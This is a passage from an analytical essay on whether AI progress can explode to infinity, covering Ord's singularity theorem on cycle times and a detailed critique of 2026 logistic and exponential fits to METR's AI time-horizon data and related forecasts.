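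Ray Kurzweil, the writer people most associate with the singularity, rejected a mathematical singularity for much the same reason as his critics. In a 2003 exchange with Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he argued that A log A was more plausible than a power of A above 1 because it avoids the infinite value. He found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world."

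His alternative still needs a distant ceiling. In the example, A grows by 12 orders of magnitude in less than three and a half years. A double exponential reaches any ceiling that a hyperbola would, only somewhat later. As described earlier, computing per dollar has also not accelerated since 2001 the way his formula required.

For equations of this kind, the gap between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity is very narrow. A log A lies in that gap, but a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push it out. Ord's more important result comes from dropping the assumption that improvement is continuous.

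### The time each cycle takes

AI systems improve in steps. People or AI systems design a successor, train it and put it to work, and only then can it help design the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, a term also used in the study of populations and epidemics.

If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, however short, A cannot reach infinity on any date. Only a finite number of cycles fit before that date, and even a very large improvement adds only a finite amount. For example, the rule f(A) = A² gives a hyperbola when growth is continuous, but only a double exponential when growth happens in steps of fixed length.

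Ord's Singularity Theorem states exactly what an infinite value requires. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. A reaches infinity on a date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The cycle lengths, added together without end, come to a finite total.
- The improvements, added together without end, grow past every level.

The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many cycles can finish by any given date. If the second fails, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many cycles. If both hold, all the cycles finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before that date.

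Neither condition can make up for the other. Suppose the cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but doesn't reach infinity by any date, because the cycle lengths have no finite sum. If the nth cycle instead lasts 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, then A does reach infinity in a finite time, even though each improvement is smaller than the last.

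Moravec had found the same boundary while refining Solomonoff's example. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years to design its successor, then infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total. If the nth is only n times as fast, a thousand generations take 15 years, a million take 29, and the total grows without limit.

Generation time and doubling time are easy to confuse. If a cycle always takes a year but each one brings many more doublings than the last, the doubling time falls toward zero while the generation time stays the same. The falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity on a particular date.

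The critics of 1960 had made a version of this objection when they said that no population can double in less than nine months. They could make it without knowing how many people the Earth could hold, because it relied only on a minimum doubling time.

### The likely phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the cycles of AI research to zero. The fastest cycles soon run out of improvements if the model stays the same. AI could shorten the slower ones, such as training and chipmaking, but each probably has a minimum length.

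In Solomonoff's example, shown in the table, successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, until the doubling time reaches its minimum and stays there.

| Shortest possible doubling | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 day | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 month | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 12.8 |
| 1 year | 11 | 41 |

If the doubling time cannot fall below three months, growth accelerates for three and a half years, over the first three doublings. The remaining 37 doublings are ordinary exponential growth, though very steep, at a constant sixteenfold a year.

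Ord expects a real intelligence explosion, if there is one, to follow roughly this course:

1. AI capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI systems take over more of the research and the cycles get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a machine's pace.
4. Capability nears one of the possible ceilings, and the curve levels off as a logistic curve does.

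The third phase depends on each cycle improving AI by a constant percentage. If each cycle added a constant amount instead, growth would eventually become linear.

This sequence contains two limits, one on speed and one on level, and forecasters could be wrong about either. During the second phase, a hyperbola might fit the data very well, and someone who extended it would expect the whole climb to end within months. During the third phase, the forecaster again has an exponential under a ceiling of unknown height, and the whole ceiling argument applies.

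### What measurements can settle

Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range, such as a company's estimate of r or evidence of rising growth rates, cannot confirm or rule out that an explosion has begun unless we already know what kind of equation progress follows. This is because whether the integral or the sum of cycle lengths is finite depends on the entire curve. Slow growth in one stretch can be offset by faster growth in another, and fast growth can fade.

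Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would be about 300 times higher after a year, but it would never reach infinity. The equation with r leaves out this kind of growth, because in that equation growth faster than exponential always follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date.

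The exponent in the population formula was estimated as 2.01, with an error of about 0.01, from two thousand years of data. This estimate didn't help predict growth over the next fifty years, because the rule behind the data had changed. Nobody is likely to measure r for AI nearly as precisely.

Nobody can conclude from an r of 1.2 that AI is heading for an explosion, or from an r of 0.8 that it is safe from one. Ord still counts such measurements as some evidence, and recommends looking at how r has been changing and how far the training cycles could shrink. Governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their training cycles take. This seems sensible, because cycle length is much easier to measure than intelligence, and a lower limit on it would be more useful for predicting the coming years than another point on a growth chart.

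Ord warns that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of progress would then happen every year. Safety research and public debate might not speed up to match, and each new model could be so far ahead of the last that people would have little chance to learn from the problems of intermediate models. At ten times the recent rate, Forethought's 40 doublings of software would take two and a half years instead of 25, but the curve would still be exponential and finite on every date.

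## What the 2026 dispute over AI time horizons shows

Forecasters rarely know how long an AI company's training cycles take, so they mostly rely instead on the length of task that an AI system can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, calls this length the "time horizon," and its chart shows time horizons growing exponentially. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its inflection point. The time horizons of models released since then show which curve predicted better.

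### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. When AI systems complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

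METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI system then attempts each task six times. For each system, METR fits the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and α and β are numbers estimated from the results. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. This curve is also logistic, but it shows how success falls as tasks get longer. It implies nothing about whether AI ability will level off over the years. To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

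An AI system with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some two-hour jobs. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often have been faster.

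### From seven months to under four

METR first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
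| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has sped up, but part of the measured increase comes from the change in tasks. Enlarging the task set lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which makes the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Long tasks are the hardest to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had actual human times for five of those and estimates for the rest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the interval was so wide because the models had nearly exhausted the task set. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that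 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, which came out on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

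The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A constant error shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out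 that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

### The logistic fit of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fit a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future, but this fit put it on June 6, 2025. The typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential (average squared errors of 27 and 340).

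The logistic curve's apparently decisive win comes largely from how they measured error. They chose the curve closest to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 173. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero would add only 29 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 10 percent would add about 300. A fit in minutes therefore follows the newest few models closely and is barely affected by the first five years of the record.

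The uncertainty in METR's estimates, measured in minutes, grows with the horizon, whereas fitting minutes would make sense if it were the same for every model. The 95 percent interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both estimates are uncertain by a factor of roughly two in either direction, which is a reason to fit logarithms instead. The curve's typical miss of 5 minutes is far smaller than the uncertainty in the newest estimates, so such a close fit is weak evidence for it.

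METR rejects logistic fits to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason follows from the earlier result that the percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. A simpler objection is that percentage growth can only fall on a logistic curve, but the table of doubling times shows it rising.

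### A ceiling of about three and a half hours

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this fit places on June 6, 2025, so the ceiling must be twice the curve's value on that date. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. A curve running between these points would be at roughly 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

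The reported error also limits how high the curve's ceiling can be. An average squared error of 27 over 15 models adds up to about 410, so the curve can be off by at most about 20 minutes for any one model. Grok 4's time horizon was 109 minutes, so the curve was no higher than about 129 minutes on June 6. Doubling that gives a ceiling of at most about 260 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. It is not among the 15 models, although METR had added it to the chart on December 19, almost seven weeks before the date on the preprint. This result alone would not be conclusive, because its 95 percent interval extended down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed less than three months later with a central estimate of 12 hours, which is well above the ceiling even allowing for the enlarged task set.

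The next table compares the logistic ceiling with three exponentials. Each exponential starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged set and runs for one year, using one of METR's doubling times from January 2026.

| Projection | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit, at its ceiling | about 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
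| Doubling every 89 days | 92 hours |
| Reported for recent models | about 40 hours |

The logistic fit was too low by a factor of more than ten. The exponentials did much better, though their forecasts differed by a factor of nearly five depending on which years of data the forecaster used. In January, Cotra combined the long-run trend with the chance that it was speeding up and gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The new figure comes from a different task set, so none of these comparisons is exact, but no plausible adjustment would bring it down from a work week to the logistic fit's three and a half hours.

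The time horizon has doubled about three more times since Opus 4.5. Those doublings rule out a ceiling at three and a half hours, but they are not evidence about whether the trend will bend when the horizon reaches a month or a year. Lindy's law supports only slightly more confidence than a year ago that the trend will last another year.

### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on a single S-curve. They also split AI ability into two technologies: the base model, and the training introduced in late 2024 that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and the two multiply:

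horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The idea is that improvements in reasoning kept growth going after base models began to level off. This explains why growth could speed up in 2024, which a single logistic curve cannot. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on June 6, 2026, a year to the day after the inflection of the simple curve.

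The paper also proves that when any number of technologies with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, ability grows exponentially until the first inflection point, keeps growing until the last, and then levels off. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of its parts' rates, and a logistic curve's rate falls from the start. The percentage growth rate of a pure product of logistic curves therefore falls throughout. The fitted model's rate can rise only because of the 1 in its formula, which makes reasoning contribute little at first.

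This model's average squared error was 204, lower than that of METR's exponential but much higher than that of the simple logistic curve. Replacing its two logistic curves with exponentials raised the error to 2,875. The researchers treat this as a sign that leveling off is more plausible within their model, but they warn that the comparisons are not rigorous because they fitted the curves by different methods and some had more adjustable parameters than others.

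This model predicted a later and milder slowdown. Its curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, then leveled off. METR's seven-month doubling trend, extended from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5, gives a time horizon of 5 to 7.5 hours on that date. Reasoning ability can at most double after its inflection point, so if base ability had nearly leveled off by then, the time horizon could reach roughly 10 to 15 hours at most. AI models that complete a week's work are well beyond that too.

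Ge and colleagues could reply that they forecast a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, so their model has not failed if an AI company made one in 2026. But this also means that the curve alone cannot forecast a plateau. The forecaster needs to know whether a breakthrough is coming, and the researchers say only knowledge of the field can answer that.

They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either alternative. They also listed the weaknesses of their own work: a small dataset, no test on data outside the fit, an unproven assumption that the technologies' effects multiply, and only two technologies. What happened afterward is compatible with all of this, but not with their stronger statement that the inflection point was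 already in the past.

The version for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, nevertheless keeps the stronger statement. It replaces the question in the preprint's title with an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still reports an inflection point that "has already passed," and now also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Comparing each forecast with later models would be a good start.

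### Four curves that fit equally well

A reanalysis on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues against confident extrapolation without predicting a plateau. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, and treats AI systems as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. Tasks that take people equally long may differ in difficulty, but METR's own method does not model difficulty separately from the time people take.

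The author then tried four shapes for how ability changes over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve that bends upward, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating curve that levels off. In this model, ability rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. All four shapes fit METR's enlarged dataset about equally well, both in how closely their predicted success rates matched the results and on a standard score for predicting results left out of the fit. But their forecasts for the 50 percent horizon differ greatly.

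| Shape of the ability curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
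| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The ranges contain 95 percent of the probability if the chosen shape is correct. The choice of shape is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the ranges. Based on the fit alone, AI systems might handle month-long tasks by 2028 or might never do so.

The author also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. Fitting it to the data barely changed the probability distribution for the date of the singularity, so the estimate came mostly from the prior ("Your priors rule here," the author writes). This is the Bayesian version of the ceiling argument, applied to real data.

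A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favor the straight line or a power law close to it. But when the author added the older models, the four shapes still fit about equally well, though none of them fit a visible kink around 2024 well.

The exchange also showed how much a horizon depends on its definition. Many users want an AI system to succeed 80 percent of the time rather than half. For the newest model in the data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80 percent horizon was 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because a few very hard tasks pull the success rate down. Using the random task instead of the average one makes the forecast date for month-long tasks 11 to 20 months later, depending on the curve.

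### How a time horizon can become infinite

A time horizon is not a physical quantity, and Ord points out that it can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If an AI system became perfectly reliable on some narrow set of tasks, its success rate would never fall to 50 percent, however long the tasks were, so its horizon on those tasks would be infinite. Ordinary software already has an effectively infinite horizon for adding columns of figures.

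Suppose an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If mistakes occur at a rate of e per hour, the 50 percent horizon is about 0.69/e hours. Now suppose engineers lower the rate by the same amount each year, from 0.20 to 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and then zero. The horizon goes from 3.5 hours to 4.6, 6.9 and 13.9, and becomes infinite in the fourth year. Although the rate falls steadily, the horizon follows a hyperbola. If the rate halved every seven months instead, the horizon would grow exponentially and stay finite.

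The ceiling argument is weaker for time horizons in one respect, because no law of physics sets a maximum horizon and a critic therefore cannot say that the trend must bend. The computing power, electricity and money that AI companies use to raise the horizon are limited, and shortages could slow the trend. But whether it would bend, and at what horizon, depends on how horizons respond to those inputs. The other half of the argument still holds, because the past record may not be enough to distinguish an early bend from a late one, whether or not a bend is certain.

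The absence of a ceiling also supports forecasts of a singularity less than it may appear to, since an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would mean that METR needed harder tasks, not that an AI was infinitely intelligent.

### Whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale

The same progress can appear as an exponential, a straight line or an S-curve, depending on what the chart measures. In the next table, an AI system's time horizon doubles every four months, and the ability index rises by one point with each doubling. The last column shows the success rate on tasks that take people an hour, assuming that the odds of success double whenever the horizon does.

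| Month | Time horizon | Ability index | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 20% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 2 hours | 3 | 67% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 hours | 5 | 89% |
| 24 | 16 hours | 6 | 94% |

The ability index rises by the same amount every four months. The last column is exactly a logistic curve with its inflection point in month 8, so someone who saw only that column might conclude that progress slowed after that month. The curve flattens only because the system is running out of one-hour tasks it still fails. Someone who saw only the horizons might instead conclude that progress was explosive.

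The time a task takes humans is easier to interpret than an index, but multiplying that time by a given factor does not always make the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

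On the enlarged task set, the frontier time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about four doublings. Three of them lie in the flat stretch, so the chart makes those two years look more impressive than they were. By the same measure, the doublings since early 2025 have been both harder and faster than the earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend reading the chart together with a plot of how human time converts into difficulty, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

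Gregory Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A forecaster can say that ability is growing exponentially, or that one model was a big leap, only with a scale whose units always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, so a small rise in a benchmark score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

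I think this defeats claims about the shape of progress in "intelligence" as such, but forecasts about particular events can avoid the problem.

 Whether an AI system can do a month of a programmer's work without help is a question with an answer, whatever the scale.

### What forecasts rest on besides the curve

Few forecasters now rely on the time-horizon chart alone. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

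METR had published an estimate of this kind five days earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the same article, METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

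The ceiling argument applies to forecasts of further acceleration, not to the finding that research has already sped up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling of the pace is equally consistent with a one-time gain from better tools and the start of a runaway process. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs evidence about the feedback itself, such as how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. The absence of visible bottlenecks is some evidence of that kind, though a shortage of chips or data may not show until research is fast enough to run into it.

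Public benchmarks also show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found one on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but the data there covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Software can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's results on judgment are consistent with that warning.

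A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, used the same explanation to predict a slowdown. It estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and predicted that the doubling time would return toward seven months in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable share of their computing. The post supplies the missing premise of the ceiling argument by identifying a specific limit. A company that spends 1 percent of its computing on reinforcement learning can increase that share at most a hundredfold. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, but the post allowed until the end of 2027. Anyone who learned how companies divide their computing could check this explanation before the trend bent, which is an advantage over a fitted S-curve.

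Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises the separate question of whether horizons on benchmarks match what AI can do at work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. For the best models of September 2026, Naam compared a projected horizon of 26.7 hours with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

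Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, as Naam's critics have objected. If 15 percent of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, an AI system would need to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Under the rule in the table above, this would cut its 80 percent horizon to a quarter of its length. If more than 20 percent were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon at all, much as a perfectly reliable system can have an infinite one. Impossible tasks affect the 50 percent horizon less, so a comparison at that level is safer.

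OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), one of Naam's sources, allows a rough comparison at that level. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of two to three hours, about a fifteenth of the work week reported for METR's tasks. Under the same rule, the rise since March corresponds to one and a half doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every 4.6 months, which is only a little slower than METR's trend. But at 80 percent success, Naam found much slower growth between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so it is not yet clear whether the gap is widening.

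This dispute matters a great deal for forecast dates, though it doesn't involve a ceiling. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI's horizon in real research grew as fast as METR's, it would reach any given level about 18 months later. If it grew at half the speed, the delay would lengthen with every doubling, and a forecaster who extended METR's curve accurately could still be years too early in predicting when AI takes over AI research.
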